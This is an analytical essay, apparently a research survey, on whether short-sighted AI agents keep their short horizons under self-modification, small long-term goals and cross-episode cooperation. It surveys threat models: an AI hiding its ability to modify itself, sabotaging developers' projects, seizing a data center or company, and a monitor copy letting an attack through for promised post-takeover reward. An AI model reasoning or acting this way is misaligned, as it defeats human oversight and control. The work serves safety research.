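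Sophistication does not always make an agent more patient. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) argues that sophisticated people put off unpleasant tasks less than naive people do, but are even more prone to take immediate rewards too soon. To see why, suppose the agent in the Monday example could also take 9 on Monday and give up the later choice. A naive agent turns down the 9 because it expects to receive the 30, which it values at 10 on Monday, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. A sophisticated agent that cannot change or restrain its Tuesday self knows that if it waits it will end up with the 16, which is worth only 8 to it on Monday, so it takes the 9. It therefore looks more short-sighted than the naive agent, even though it has the same preferences and understands them better.

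The agent that postpones its reward forever can avoid this problem entirely if it knows how its later selves will act. Lattimore and Hutter treat each step's self as a separate player who controls one move, and look for patterns of behavior that no player would want to break when its turn comes. They find exactly two. In one, the agent would collect at any even-numbered step and wait at any odd-numbered one. The step-2 self knows that if it waits, the step-3 self will wait too, so it collects 2/3. The step-1 self wanted this outcome, so it has no reason to change anything.

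In the other pattern, the agent would collect at odd-numbered steps. The step-1 self foresees that the step-2 self would wait, so it takes 1/2 immediately. It would give up as much as 1/6 to make the step-2 self collect instead. Because the step-1 self moves first, it could perhaps steer the later selves toward the better pattern, but Lattimore and Hutter say there has been surprisingly little study of how such players would settle on a pattern. They recommend avoiding the problem by giving agents time-consistent preferences.

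Some agents reverse their choices without inner conflict. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a philosophical discussion of these models, gives the example of someone who enjoys wine occasionally but not two days in a row. This person may want wine today but prefer none on day ten, because they know they will drink wine on day nine. When day ten comes, they will still prefer none, so their present and future selves agree.

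Poor forecasting can also look like impatience. In an economic model by Xavier Gabaix and a coauthor, agents systematically reverse their choices because they foresee the future imperfectly. They don't want to commit themselves in advance, and they discount the future less when they are more intelligent or spend more time thinking about a choice. An AI like this would act more patiently after reflection, even though its values hadn't changed.

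### Binding a later self instead of rewriting it

A sophisticated agent does not have to change its preferences to get what it wants. Strotz distinguished two strategies. In what he called precommitment, people restrict their later choices or attach a penalty to the wrong one. Strotz did this himself by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. In consistent planning, people accept that they won't follow some plans, and choose the best of those they will. The sophisticated agent that takes 9 on Monday is planning consistently.

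In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a small penalty would be enough to make the agent wait for the 30. On Tuesday the agent values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15. If on Monday it arranges a fine of 2 for taking the 16, that option will be worth only 14 on Tuesday, so the agent will wait. It gets the result it wanted on Monday without changing its discount function, 1/(1 + t).

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest a harsher method, in which the agent makes its later self less intelligent or withholds some information from it. The later self would know what the earlier one wanted and that the earlier one was a better judge, so it might follow the old plan to avoid a bad mistake. This works only if the earlier self can foresee most of the situations the later one will face. Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason people do not bind themselves more often, since they will also give something up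 to keep their options open. An agent in an unpredictable environment might therefore prefer to rewrite its weights, which would leave its later self free to respond to surprises. In a predictable environment, it could bind itself whenever a conflict arose and keep its moving horizon indefinitely.

### Other reasons to leave the inconsistency alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons, including binding, why an agent might not rewrite its discount function, at least at first. The simplest is that its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function because they believed they had got it right.

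An agent might also dislike the change itself. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of a person who wants to marry someone extremely charitable but dislikes being neglected in favor of strangers. That person could be happier without the dislike and still want to keep it, because they don't want to stop minding when someone they love neglects them. An AI with several goals might likewise accept some conflict between its goals rather than give one up.

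Two more reasons concern timing. An AI that is still weak might postpone the change to hide from its developers that it can modify itself. A very powerful AI might have better uses for its first few nanoseconds, because the universe is expanding and any delay in collecting distant resources puts some of them permanently out of reach. Both reasons assume an agent that already cares about the far future. An agent with a one-hour window would not hide its abilities for a year to gain an advantage later, though it would refuse any change whose losses outweighed what it could gain within the hour.

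The last reason is that the agent needs a reliable clock to keep track of m, and relativity makes elapsed time depend on speed and gravity. If an AI sent a copy of itself to another solar system at close to the speed of light, less time would pass for the copy. When the copy returned, the two might disagree about how much to discount. Restoring an AI from an old backup could have the same effect if the backup counted time from its own memory.

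The gain may also be too small to matter. Lattimore and Hutter's upper limit on regret is low if the weights change little from one step to the next. Suppose an agent discounts by 10 percent per step and calculates only 100 steps ahead. It technically has a sliding window, but the weight at the edge of that window is only about 0.00003, so the agent has almost nothing to repair.

### Which way the horizon moves

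If the agent rewrites itself by the method Miller and Yampolskiy describe, whether its horizon gets longer or shorter follows from the formulas. Their paper does not work this out, and only the hyperbolic half of the derivation below has a precedent among these sources. In a 2012 blog post, *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski observed that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one point in time, and that its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

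An unmodified hyperbolic agent always gives a reward one day away half the weight of an immediate reward. If it freezes the weight it gives each date, then m days later an immediate reward has weight 1/(1 + m) and a reward one day away has weight 1/(2 + m), so a day's delay leaves (1 + m)/(2 + m) of the reward's value. This fraction is 1/2 on the day of the change, 10/11 after nine days, and 99/100 after 98 days. The agent becomes almost indifferent to a day's delay, although its priorities have stayed the same since the change.

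Suppose an agent with a three-step window will choose at step 2 between 5 coins at step 3 and 6 coins at step 4. At step 1 it wants its later self to take the 5 coins, because step 4 lies outside its window. At step 2 it would count both steps equally and take the 6. So at step 1 it has a strong motive to freeze the weights it gives to each step, and it would pay almost 5 coins to do so. After freezing, it gives weight 1 to steps 1, 2 and 3 and weight 0 to every later step. It then looks one step ahead at step 2, considers only the present at step 3, and cares about nothing from step 4 onward.

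The table shows how much of a reward's value survives one more step of delay after each kind of agent freezes its weights.

| Steps since the change | Geometric agent (k = 0.9) | Hyperbolic agent | Agent with a three-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | No reward counts |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | No reward counts |

The difference comes from the shape of the discount function. In *Decreasing Impatience*, the economist Drazen Prelec studied a property that hyperbolic functions share. The proportional loss from one more day of delay shrinks as a reward gets further away, which means that the logarithm of the discount function is convex. An agent with this property becomes more patient after freezing because it moves onto the flatter part of its curve. For a geometric agent, the proportional loss is the same everywhere,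 so freezing changes nothing. With a sliding window, the proportional loss is zero until the edge and total beyond it, so freezing brings the agent closer to the edge.

An agent can become more patient without gaining a longer horizon. Suppose an agent gives weight 1/(1 + t) to rewards t days away, up to nine days, and weight 0 to anything later. If it fixes these weights to calendar dates on day 0, then by day 8 a day's delay leaves 9/10 of a reward's value, but a reward on day 10 still counts for nothing. Fixing the weights cannot give weight to a date that had none beforehand. The ordinary hyperbolic agent can become so patient only because it already gave every future date some weight. It therefore had a beyond-episode goal from the start, though its impatience made the goal hard to see.

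The three-step agent's motive for change doesn't determine what happens after step 3. Its step-1 self doesn't care what happens then, so it might write a rule that restores the old window at step 4. The step-4 self would then have the same reason to freeze its own weights, which would cover steps 4, 5 and 6. If this continued, the agent would have three-step episodes that never overlap, so its selves would no longer conflict. Its sliding window would have become an episode-bounded preference. The step-1 self would be just as content with a longer-sighted successor, but the inconsistency gives it no reason to prefer one.

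All of this assumes that the agent judges the change by its current weights. abramdemski describes another way to end the conflict, in which the present self accepts its later selves' steep discounting, as people do when they decide to live in the present. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent would not do this, because it would be worse off by its present weights. An agent that valued agreement with its later selves for its own sake might. If it had a sliding window, it could shrink the window to the present moment, so that no two selves cared about the same reward, or extend it forever, so that they all cared about the same rewards. Either change would end the conflict, so the agent would need some further reason to choose the longer horizon.

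## A short-sighted agent with small errors or a small long-term goal

So far the coin collector has always picked the best available action and given coins after the episode a weight of exactly zero. A trained system is unlikely to match this. It will make small mistakes, and it may care slightly about the distant future while caring much more about the current episode. These flaws might hardly show in its everyday behavior, but an agent that doesn't care what its later selves want has little reason to guard against the changes they can lead to.

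### Errors that grow with time

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied the effect of mistakes in the model where Everitt and colleagues had proved that a realistic agent keeps its goals. They let the agent make choices slightly worse than the best one.

As before, the agent scores between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts by γ, so its highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). It can replace its policy at any step without penalty. The agent is an "ε-optimizer" if its expected total is at most ε below the best possible total.

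Tětek and colleagues proved that by step t such an agent may have adopted a policy that is worse than its original one by as much as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

counting rewards from step t onward. The proof is short. Suppose the policy in force at step t will lose an amount δ from then on. At step 1 that loss is t − 1 steps away, so the agent counts it as γ^(t−1) × δ. An ε-optimizer can't lose more than ε in total, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The other part of the formula is there because no agent can lose more than the highest possible total. If ε is 0, the loss is 0 at every step, which gives back Everitt and colleagues' result.

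The table shows the largest possible loss for ε = 0.01.

| Step | γ = 0.5 (highest total: 2) | γ = 0.99 (highest total: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.0104 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.0107 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.0108 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 918 | 2 | 100 |

The impatient agent can lose everything by step 9, while the patient one can't until about step 918. This comparison is a little unfair, because the allowed loss of 0.01 is a larger share of the impatient agent's highest total (2) than of the patient agent's (100). If both may lose 0.5 percent of their highest total, the patient agent can lose everything by step 529, which is still far later than step 9.

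The numbers in the table rise smoothly, but an agent that reaches them can change abruptly. Suppose the impatient agent earns 1 at every step up to step 8, then hands over to a successor that earns nothing. At step 1, the missing rewards are worth only about 0.008 to the agent, so it is still an ε-optimizer. By step 9, it is losing all the reward it could still have earned. Tětek and colleagues use a similar agent to show that the limit is nearly exact.

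The limit is also an average over everything that might happen. In an unlikely situation the agent may lose everything much sooner, because failing only in that situation lowers a plan's expected value only slightly.

### What errors can do to a short horizon

Tětek and colleagues leave the study of agents with a finite horizon and no discounting to future work, but their proof also applies to these agents. If the agent at step 1 gives weight d to what happens at a later time, the loss at that time can be at most ε/d. For the coin collector, d is 1 until minute ten, so it can't lose more than ε coins within the episode, however often it rewrites itself. After minute ten, d is 0, so the loss has no limit.

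The agent is already indifferent to what happens after the episode, so mistakes allow nothing new there. But they do weaken one protection. A collector that chose perfectly would refuse any rewrite that lost it part of a coin, while one that makes errors may give up as much as ε for a rewrite that brings it nothing. Mistakes matter more for an agent that discounts steeply but never to zero. It prefers to keep its goals, but its preference is so weak for distant steps that a small error can outweigh it.

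The agent never loses more than ε by the standards it has at step 1. The later losses matter to someone who cares about later steps for their own sake. Tětek and colleagues have in mind developers who want good long-run results and use a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

Thinking harder about its own fallibility may not help the agent, because in this model its reasoning about its mistakes is subject to the same error. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that can reason more precisely about their own limits than about the rest of the world, to see whether they would be more reluctant to modify themselves.

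The theorem describes the worst case. It assumes that the agent can make any change at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes the act of changing, and that no human steps in to correct it. Not all flaws grow this way. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor can lose no more with self-modification than without it. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and its discount factor γ is 0.5, it can lose at most 0.04, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. So discounting more steeply than its developers intended does not by itself lead such an agent to make further changes.

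The theorem also measures only lost value, not how far ahead an agent looks. The successor in the example above is idle, not far-sighted. A collector whose goal drifts might end up wanting stamps, or wanting only the coins in the next minute. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked under written statements of values, which they could edit in some of the runs. According to a preliminary reading, the edited statements became longer and more specific to the task. Across six versions of the values, average scores varied three times as much when the agents could not edit the statements. The values drifted toward the work at hand, which does not support the idea that freedom to revise one's values leads to distant goals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, treats the mathematical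 results as conditional on their assumptions. It lists as an open problem how to test whether requirements on an AI's behavior survive repeated revisions.

### A small long-term goal that breaks ties

We should expect longer horizons in particular only if something pushes in that direction. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research proposed one possibility in a January 2026 essay about AIs that aim to do well in training or to stay in use, a group that includes reward-seekers. He expects these AIs to also have small long-term goals, some of them accidents of training. He thinks the long-term goals are somewhat likely to prevail when the AI reflects, because an AI has little reason to deliberately preserve a goal such as "maximize current reward." Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* had already applied the same reasoning to copies of an AI that share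 a memory, though it called the risk speculative.

A small calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Let the collector rank its options by

U = S + w × L,

where S is the number of coins it gets in the current episode, L is the number of coins it and its successors get in all later episodes, and w is a small weight, say 0.001. It can choose between two changes to itself, which are both free and take effect when the next episode begins. After change A, each successor will care only about coins in its own episode. After change B, its successors will care about coins over all time.

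The collector gets 10 coins in the current episode either way, so S does not distinguish the two changes. Suppose that later episodes bring in a total of 1,000 coins after change A, because each successor sells tools that the next one could have used, and 5,000 after change B. With a weight of 0.001 on later coins, A is worth 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 11 to the collector, and B is worth 10 + 0.001 × 5,000 = 15. With a weight of one in a million, the values are 10.001 and 10.005. The collector prefers B at any weight above zero.

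The size of the weight determines only how much the collector would give up for change B, which is at most 4 coins at a weight of 0.001 and 0.004 of a coin at a weight of one in a million. Once it has made the change, its successors give later coins their full weight, however small the original weight was.

Tomorrow's collector would have had a reason to oppose change B, since it would rather devote everything to tomorrow's coins. But today's collector doesn't share that short-term want. The short-term wants of different episodes are about different coins, so they give the selves no common interest in staying short-sighted. The long-term goal concerns largely the same coins in every episode, so each self has the same reason to make the change, and only one needs an opportunity to do it. If a free opportunity came up at random in one episode out of every hundred, the chance of at least one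 in 300 episodes would be about 95 percent. After the change, the collector has Gandhi's reason to refuse to change back.

The agent doesn't have to make a mistake for this to happen. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's later versions will act optimally by its original utility function. After the first episode, only w × L remains of the collector's original function, and multiplying by a small number doesn't change which plan is best, so the collector's successors will pursue only long-term coins. An agent's tendency to preserve its goals protected the short horizon until the end of the episode, but it undermines that horizon if the agent has any long-term goal.

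But a long-term goal doesn't always favor successors with long horizons. Suppose L measured how well humans kept control of AI over the next century, and the collector believed that short-sighted successors would be easier to control. The collector would then choose change A for a long-term reason. Mallen makes the related point that an AI that mainly seeks reward but also has a small wish to behave well may do better work once it believes it is outside training and faces no other threat of modification.

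### Where the small goal shows and where it comes from

A small long-term goal can have no visible effect on an AI's behavior in one situation and determine it in another. One way to find reward-seekers is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Mallen expects a small long-term goal to make little difference in this test, because the immediate reward is so large that the AI will take it, even though doing so reveals its misalignment and may stop its developers from deploying it.

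The goal could matter much more when the AI has a chance to sabotage its developers' later projects. If the AI is unlikely to get caught soon, it loses almost no reward by sabotaging them, and its short-term goals give it no reason to worry about getting caught years later. Developers could therefore run a fair test, correctly conclude that they have a reward-seeker, and still be wrong about what it will do when its choice has little effect on its reward.

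Some researchers think that a useful AI will almost necessarily have long-term goals. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, argues that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, and that these give an AI an incentive to merge or remove goals it has only in certain contexts. For example, a person who chases ice cream whenever they see it gets less done, and will notice this and try to correct it. If Gillen is right, the long-term goal does more than break ties, because it gives the AI a reason to get rid of its distracting short-term wants.

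A commenter replied that a highly capable AI must be able to work toward goals, but that those goals can depend on the context. An AI can be very good at research without habitually optimizing the whole universe for one thing. Gillen largely accepted the distinction but thought an AI with context-dependent goals would be unstable, because training and its own activity would both push it toward a fixed goal. He also said that the strength of this push varies and that he didn't know how hard it is to remove the inconsistencies in such an AI's goals. His argument is most relevant to AIs that developers train for long projects. An AI that answers one question at a time could be useful without any long-term goal.

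Anders, writing on the forum LessWrong, suggests another source of a long-term goal. Texts about AI tend to refer to a model by name, as if it were a single individual. A model trained on such texts may begin reinforcement learning with a self-concept that includes all its copies, and seek reward for all of them instead of for the current episode. The long-term goal would then exist before reinforcement learning had done anything to create or remove it.

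### When the short-term wants are satisfied

In the calculation above, the long-term goal settled the choice because neither change reduced what the agent could get in the current episode. Ties like this might be rare for a collector that always wants more coins, but they become common if it stops wanting more after a certain number.

Suppose the collector wants ten coins in the current episode and places no value on any beyond that. It also gives each coin in later episodes a weight of 0.001. Each minute it can gather 2 coins or build part of a machine that will produce 100 coins in later episodes. For the first five minutes, gathering is worth 2 to it and building is worth 0.1, so it gathers. It then has its ten coins, so gathering is worth 0. Building is still worth 0.1, so it builds for the rest of the episode. Its goals and their weights haven't changed, but to an observer it would seem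 to switch from short-sighted to far-sighted halfway through the episode.

A satisfied agent also gives up less by modifying itself. If the collector spent minute two rewriting itself, it would miss out on 2 coins. By minute seven, it can rewrite itself without giving up anything it wants in this episode, so even a tiny long-term goal is enough to motivate the rewrite.

Mallen gives this as another reason to expect longer horizons in AIs that want influence over what gets done in deployment. Such an AI behaves well enough to pass its developers' inspection, and they deploy it without further training. It keeps performing well so they won't withdraw it, but it can't gain much more influence in the near term. A small concern for its influence in later years then affects its decisions more. Mallen thinks it might try to take control of the data center, the company or the world to secure its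 position if it had the opportunity.

Satisficers have a similar weakness, as the title of an older essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, suggests. But an agent that has what it wants may first try to make sure of it. A collector that is only 90 percent sure of its ten coins could gain up to 1 by removing the doubt, more than the 0.1 it gets from building the machine. At 99.9 percent it could gain at most 0.01, so building the machine is worth more. The agent therefore acts on its long-term goal only when it is almost certain that its short-term wants are secure.

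This matters in practice because some researchers want developers to deliberately satisfy their AIs' short-term wants. Redwood Research proposed in May 2026 that developers give reward-seekers and similar AIs most of what they want as long as the AIs appear to cooperate, which would give them less reason to rebel. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further and suggests training a model to value a good score on its current task for its own sake. Developers could then satisfy this desire in deployment by telling the model that it had scored well.

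Whether this is wise depends on what else the model cares about. If it mostly wants to help, satisfying its desire for a good score frees it to help. If it has a small ambitious goal, satisfying that desire removes the main thing competing with the goal. The May essay acknowledges both possibilities. The proposal is therefore riskiest for models whose other goals developers understand least.

### Costs, training and rules of conduct

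The simplest reply to Mallen's argument is that changing oneself takes effort. If change B costs the collector c coins in the current episode, the collector will make the change only if w × (the extra later coins) exceeds c. With 4,000 extra coins and a w of one in a million, a cost of a hundredth of a coin is enough to stop it. A change may have other near-term drawbacks. In a footnote, Mallen concedes that long-term goals may not give an AI the strongest interest in its future motives, since changing them also has effects in the short and medium term.

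This protection is weaker when a change takes little effort, such as writing one sentence in a file that later copies will read, than when it requires retraining a large model. The protection is also weaker when the AI expects to gain more. If it expects 4 billion extra coins instead of 4,000, even a weight of one in a million makes the change worth 4,000 coins to it. But an AI like that would also sacrifice current reward for the long term whenever the gain looked large enough, and its developers could see it do so in training.

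Developers can also try to train the long-term goal away. As Carlsmith suggests, they can deliberately offer the model trades of current coins for later ones and train it to refuse. But at a weight of 0.001, the collector will give up one coin now only for more than 1,000 later, so developers who never offer more than 100 later coins for a current one will find no sign of the goal. And a goal that only breaks ties doesn't reduce reward, so training can discourage it only through the effort of thinking about it.

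Traps work best before the model understands that it is in training. Carlsmith notes that afterwards, a model that wants coins over all time might guard its goal by turning down the offer. But the model would have to give the long term enough weight to plan around it, and one that gives it a weight of 0.001 might not find the planning worthwhile. Anders thinks that AIs seeking reward beyond the episode may survive if the pressure against them is weak or absent, and considers it moderately likely that some would adapt by guarding their goals.

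A goal that makes no difference in training might also fade. Mallen argues this about schemers, whose reasoning includes a step connecting good behavior to a long-term aim. A model that never needs that step to earn reward may lose it. The same could happen to a small long-term goal that never affects what the model does. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds that if long-term motives were easier to reach than short-term ones, training would probably have produced them already. The commenter expects selection among an AI's written memories during deployment to be milder than reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to doubt that long-term goals will often appear from nothing in deployment. It is less reassuring about a weak goal that is already there, because deployment may be the first time the model can act on it freely.

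Rules of conduct can block the change more directly. An AI may refuse to alter its own values, whatever the consequences, because it considers this a breach of trust. Such a rule is compatible with a short horizon because it concerns what the AI is doing now. In the collector's formula, it subtracts a penalty from change B in the current episode, so the two changes no longer tie. If the penalty is larger than w × (the extra later coins), the collector keeps its short horizon. If the rule is absolute, no long-term gain can outweigh it. Redwood Research's May essay recommends training AIs to have rules and virtues that oppose the development of power-seeking values. Some developers already train for related rules. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, which would plausibly rule out secretly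 changing their goals.

A rule like this violates an assumption of Tětek and colleagues' theorem, that the agent's utility function doesn't penalize self-modification. They list utility functions that penalize it among the possible safeguards and say that their strength and stability need more research. Stability is harder to get in a short-sighted agent, because the collector doesn't care whether its successor keeps the rule. If the rule forbids only a change of horizon, the collector could drop the rule in one episode and lengthen its horizon in the next. To last, the rule must also forbid the agent from removing it.

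## Short-sighted agents that cooperate across episodes

An agent with no long-term goal may still act as if it had one. It might do its successor a favor because it takes its own choice as evidence that its predecessor did the same, or because it expects someone to reward the favor. In both cases its goals are unchanged, but it reasons in an unusual way about how to achieve them.

### A button that costs the next episode ten

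*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button. Pressing it gives the agent 1 reward in the current episode but takes 10 from the agent in the next. The essay treats pressing as the safe choice, because an agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, as a schemer does. One reader found the setup odd, since episodes in reinforcement learning don't normally affect each other. Another replied that the episodes are linked on purpose, because the link can reveal a concern for later episodes that would otherwise stay hidden.

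Whether a short-sighted agent presses depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose an action based on its beliefs and preferences. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action it expects to cause the best results. It treats anything the action can't affect, such as a choice someone has already made, as fixed. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest expected result given that it takes that action. It may therefore favor an action because taking it is evidence of something good that the agent can't affect.

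The agent can lose 10 only if its predecessor pressed. Suppose it doesn't know whether that happened. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed, given that the agent itself presses, and let r be the same probability given that the agent refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10r, so an evidential reasoner refrains if p exceeds r by more than 0.1.

| p | r | Value of pressing | Value of refraining | Evidential reasoner |
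|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −4 | −5 | Presses |
| 55% | 45% | −4.5 | −4.5 | Indifferent |
| 60% | 40% | −5 | −4 | Refrains |
| 100% | 0% | −9 | 0 | Refrains |

A causal reasoner uses the same probability for both actions, because nothing it does now can change what its predecessor did. Pressing is always better by 1, so the reasoner presses.

The last row describes an agent that is sure its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this kind of cooperation superrationality and compares it to a deal in which each agent refrains if and only if the one before it did. The calculation does not include the 10 that the next agent would lose.

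### What the agent must not know

The deal depends on the agent not knowing whether a predecessor pressed. If it can see from its reward whether it has already lost 10, its own choice gives it no further evidence about its predecessor, so p equals r and it presses either way. An agent that knows it is in the first episode also presses, because it has no predecessor. If every agent knows its own episode number and how the others reason, the second can infer that the first pressed, the third can infer that the second did, and they all press.

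An agent that is unsure which episode it is in can still cooperate. If it assigns probability q to having a predecessor, it refrains from pressing when q × (p − r) is more than 0.1. With only two episodes and no way to tell them apart, q is 0.5, so it refrains when p − r is more than 0.2.

*Non-myopia stories* tells the same story with a stamp collector that cares only about the stamps it collects today. Today's collector reasons that yesterday's was much like it and probably made similar decisions. If it acts to increase tomorrow's stamps, that suggests yesterday's collector acted to increase today's. Every collector except the first gains from this, and even the first might take part, because it assigns some probability to there having been earlier versions that did.

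Uncertainty about the current step can also lead an agent to cooperate without evidential reasoning. In another version of the button from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing it gives an agent 1 reward but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. If an agent thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past that step, it expects to lose more than it would gain, so it refrains. A causal reasoner would also refrain to protect its own reward, since it might be one of the later agents, provided that its own press lowers its own reward.

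### What training does to such agents

*Non-myopia stories* counters its own example by pointing out that training on single episodes selects against this cooperation, because an agent that works on tomorrow's stamps earns less reward today.

What the agents learn depends on the algorithm, as Carlsmith explains in *Two concepts of an "episode"*. In his example, each day's agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that received a gift ends up with 11 if it takes and 10 if it gives. Without a gift, it ends up with 1 if it takes and 0 if it gives. Taking earns 1 more in both cases, which is why the policy-gradient agents learned to take. The method does not credit an agent for having started the day with a gift. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory.

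He is not certain that this explanation is complete. Suppose the algorithm strengthens an action according to how far the reward exceeded expectations. An agent that sees a 50 percent chance of having received a gift expects a reward of 5 from giving. If it did receive a gift, it gets 10 when it gives, so training might reinforce giving. If it didn't, it gets 0, which weakens giving by the same amount. The two effects cancel out as long as the agent is as likely to have received a gift when it takes as when it gives.

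*Non-myopia stories* describes two cases in which training wouldn't correct cooperation across episodes. A deployed model that is no longer being trained could cooperate without being corrected. And training would reinforce a trade that raised the model's reward, for example by leading it to behave well in order to deceive its developers. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects policy-gradient training to produce reward-seekers that don't cooperate with their copies, but only if the training includes situations that are similar enough. If no episode affects another, cooperation between them doesn't reduce reward, so training has nothing to correct.

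A deceptive model would also need something to trade for. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests this might be the model's own existence, since the model might have been changed beyond recognition if its predecessors had revealed themselves. It might also be deployment, which is unlikely for any given copy but might be worth a great deal to it. An agent that wants only a high score on the current episode would care about existence or deployment only to the extent that they affected that score.

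### Payment after the episode

A short-sighted agent might also cooperate with someone who does not have power yet. Whoever ends up in control, human or AI, could look through old records and reward the AIs that helped. In his May essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that this would take so few resources that those in control will probably do at least some of it. An AI could anticipate the reward without ever hearing from them. If it expected its developers to lose control, it might start working for whoever it expected to replace them.

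This version needs an agent that cares about later calendar time. Suppose an AI helps with a plot in 2026, the plot succeeds, and in 2031 the plotters raise the recorded reward for that episode. If the AI wants its episode to end up with the highest possible reward, whenever that reward comes, it cares about what happens in 2031. If it wants only reward that arrives before the episode ends, the later increase does not give it any of that reward. In a January essay for Redwood Research, Mallen also limits retroactive reward to AIs that are not short-sighted in calendar time.

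The two goals are easy to confuse because both concern "reward for this episode." Carlsmith describes a model that wants a number in a database never to be edited, which gives it a reason to gain and keep power indefinitely. He therefore advises caution about changing the rewards for finished episodes, since this could train a model to care about later edits. He doesn't count such a model as seeking reward on the episode, though he considers the two closely related.

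Even an AI that cares about 2031 has to believe that the winners will reward it for its help. By then they already have that help and gain nothing further by rewarding it. Decision theorists call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if he expects to be paid in town, but a hitchhiker who reasons causally has no reason to pay once he gets there, so a driver who foresees this leaves him behind.

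Mallen considers AIs that care only about the reward for a single action. In theory, he says, reinforcement learning selects for agents that don't return each other's favors. But an AI that controlled the whole reward system would give up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, so a slight regard for them, or a habit of honoring deals that are valuable and easy to keep, could be enough to make it do so. Free-riding is another problem. If every AI gets the maximum reward after a takeover, whether or not it helped, each may prefer to let others risk getting caught. The winners could reward each AI according to its contribution, but they might judge contributions badly.

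The issue could come up when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. The monitored copy might promise the monitor a reward after a takeover in exchange for letting an attack through. Mallen thinks the monitor may be too short-sighted to care. Developers could also discard the monitor's outputs, so that nobody could later reward it by training on them.

### Payment inside a simulation

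An agent with a strictly short horizon could still respond to a reward it expected before the episode ended. In a footnote, Carlsmith describes a scenario in which an AI comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation run by misaligned AIs that have already taken over the world. It expects them to reward or punish it, within the episode, according to whether it supports an AI takeover. The simulators do this to influence the few short-sighted AIs that lived before the takeover and could help or hinder it. Those AIs can't tell that they are not simulated, so they help too. Researchers call this kind of influence anthropic capture.

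The AI may help even if it is unlikely to be in a simulation. Suppose that helping reduces its reward by 1 in the real world and increases it by 100 in such a simulation. If s is the probability that it is in the simulation, the AI helps when 100s is more than 1 − s, which is true for any s above about 1 percent. This holds even if the AI reasons causally, because in the simulation its help causes the reward.

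The calculation leaves out humans who kept control and could run simulations that reward AIs for refusing to help. If the AI thought both kinds of simulation were equally likely and offered equal rewards, the two incentives would cancel out, leaving only what it would lose by helping. Carlsmith objects that the story depends on specific conclusions, including that the simulators are misaligned AIs and not humans or someone else. The AI and the simulators must also hold particular views about decision theory and about how to reason about one's place in the world. For example, a simulator that reasoned causally would see no point in running the simulations, because the takeover would already have happened. Carlsmith considers the argument highly speculative and does not base his case for scheming on it.

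Training may do little to remove this kind of reasoning. The commenter who expected reward-seekers not to cooperate with their copies made an exception for anthropic capture, guessing that simulators would want the same behavior during training that training rewards. An AI would then lose no reward by caring about its simulators. Another commenter doubted that developers could fix the problem by making an AI certain of its situation, since it could be certain that it was in a simulation. Developers would have to make it believe specifically that it was not in one, and the commenter didn't think anyone could yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

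### Whether the preference has changed

The reasons for helping differ in what they require of the agent and in what would remove them.

| Reason to act for the long term | Needs concern for later calendar time? | Works on a causal reasoner? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its choice is evidence about its predecessor's | No | No | Learning what the predecessor did |
| It may already be one of the later agents | No | Yes | Learning the date |
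| Someone may reward it after the episode | Yes | Yes | Confidence that nobody will pay |
| Someone may reward it inside a simulation | No | Yes | Confidence that it is not in one |

An agent that responds to payment that comes after the episode already had a goal extending beyond the episode. In the other cases, the agent's preference stays limited to the episode, but the prediction that it will neglect the future is wrong. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) likewise uses "value myopia" for agents that place no value on future rewards, and warns that they may still have long-term incentives.

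In the button example, it can be hard to distinguish an agent that cares about the next episode from a short-sighted evidential reasoner. An agent that gives the next episode's reward a weight of w refrains if 10w is more than 1, which means w is above 0.1. The evidential reasoner refrains if p − r is above 0.1. If w and p − r were both 0.2, the two agents would refrain by the same margin. But if both learned that their predecessor had pressed, only the evidential reasoner would press. Developers could therefore tell the agents apart by telling them that their predecessor had pressed, provided the agents believed it.

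Mallen's January essay counts AIs that respond to retroactive or simulated rewards as schemers when it compares risks. This grouping makes sense for a developer who needs to know what an AI will do. But it combines agents whose goals reach past the episode with agents whose goals do not, and that difference matters for reflective stability.

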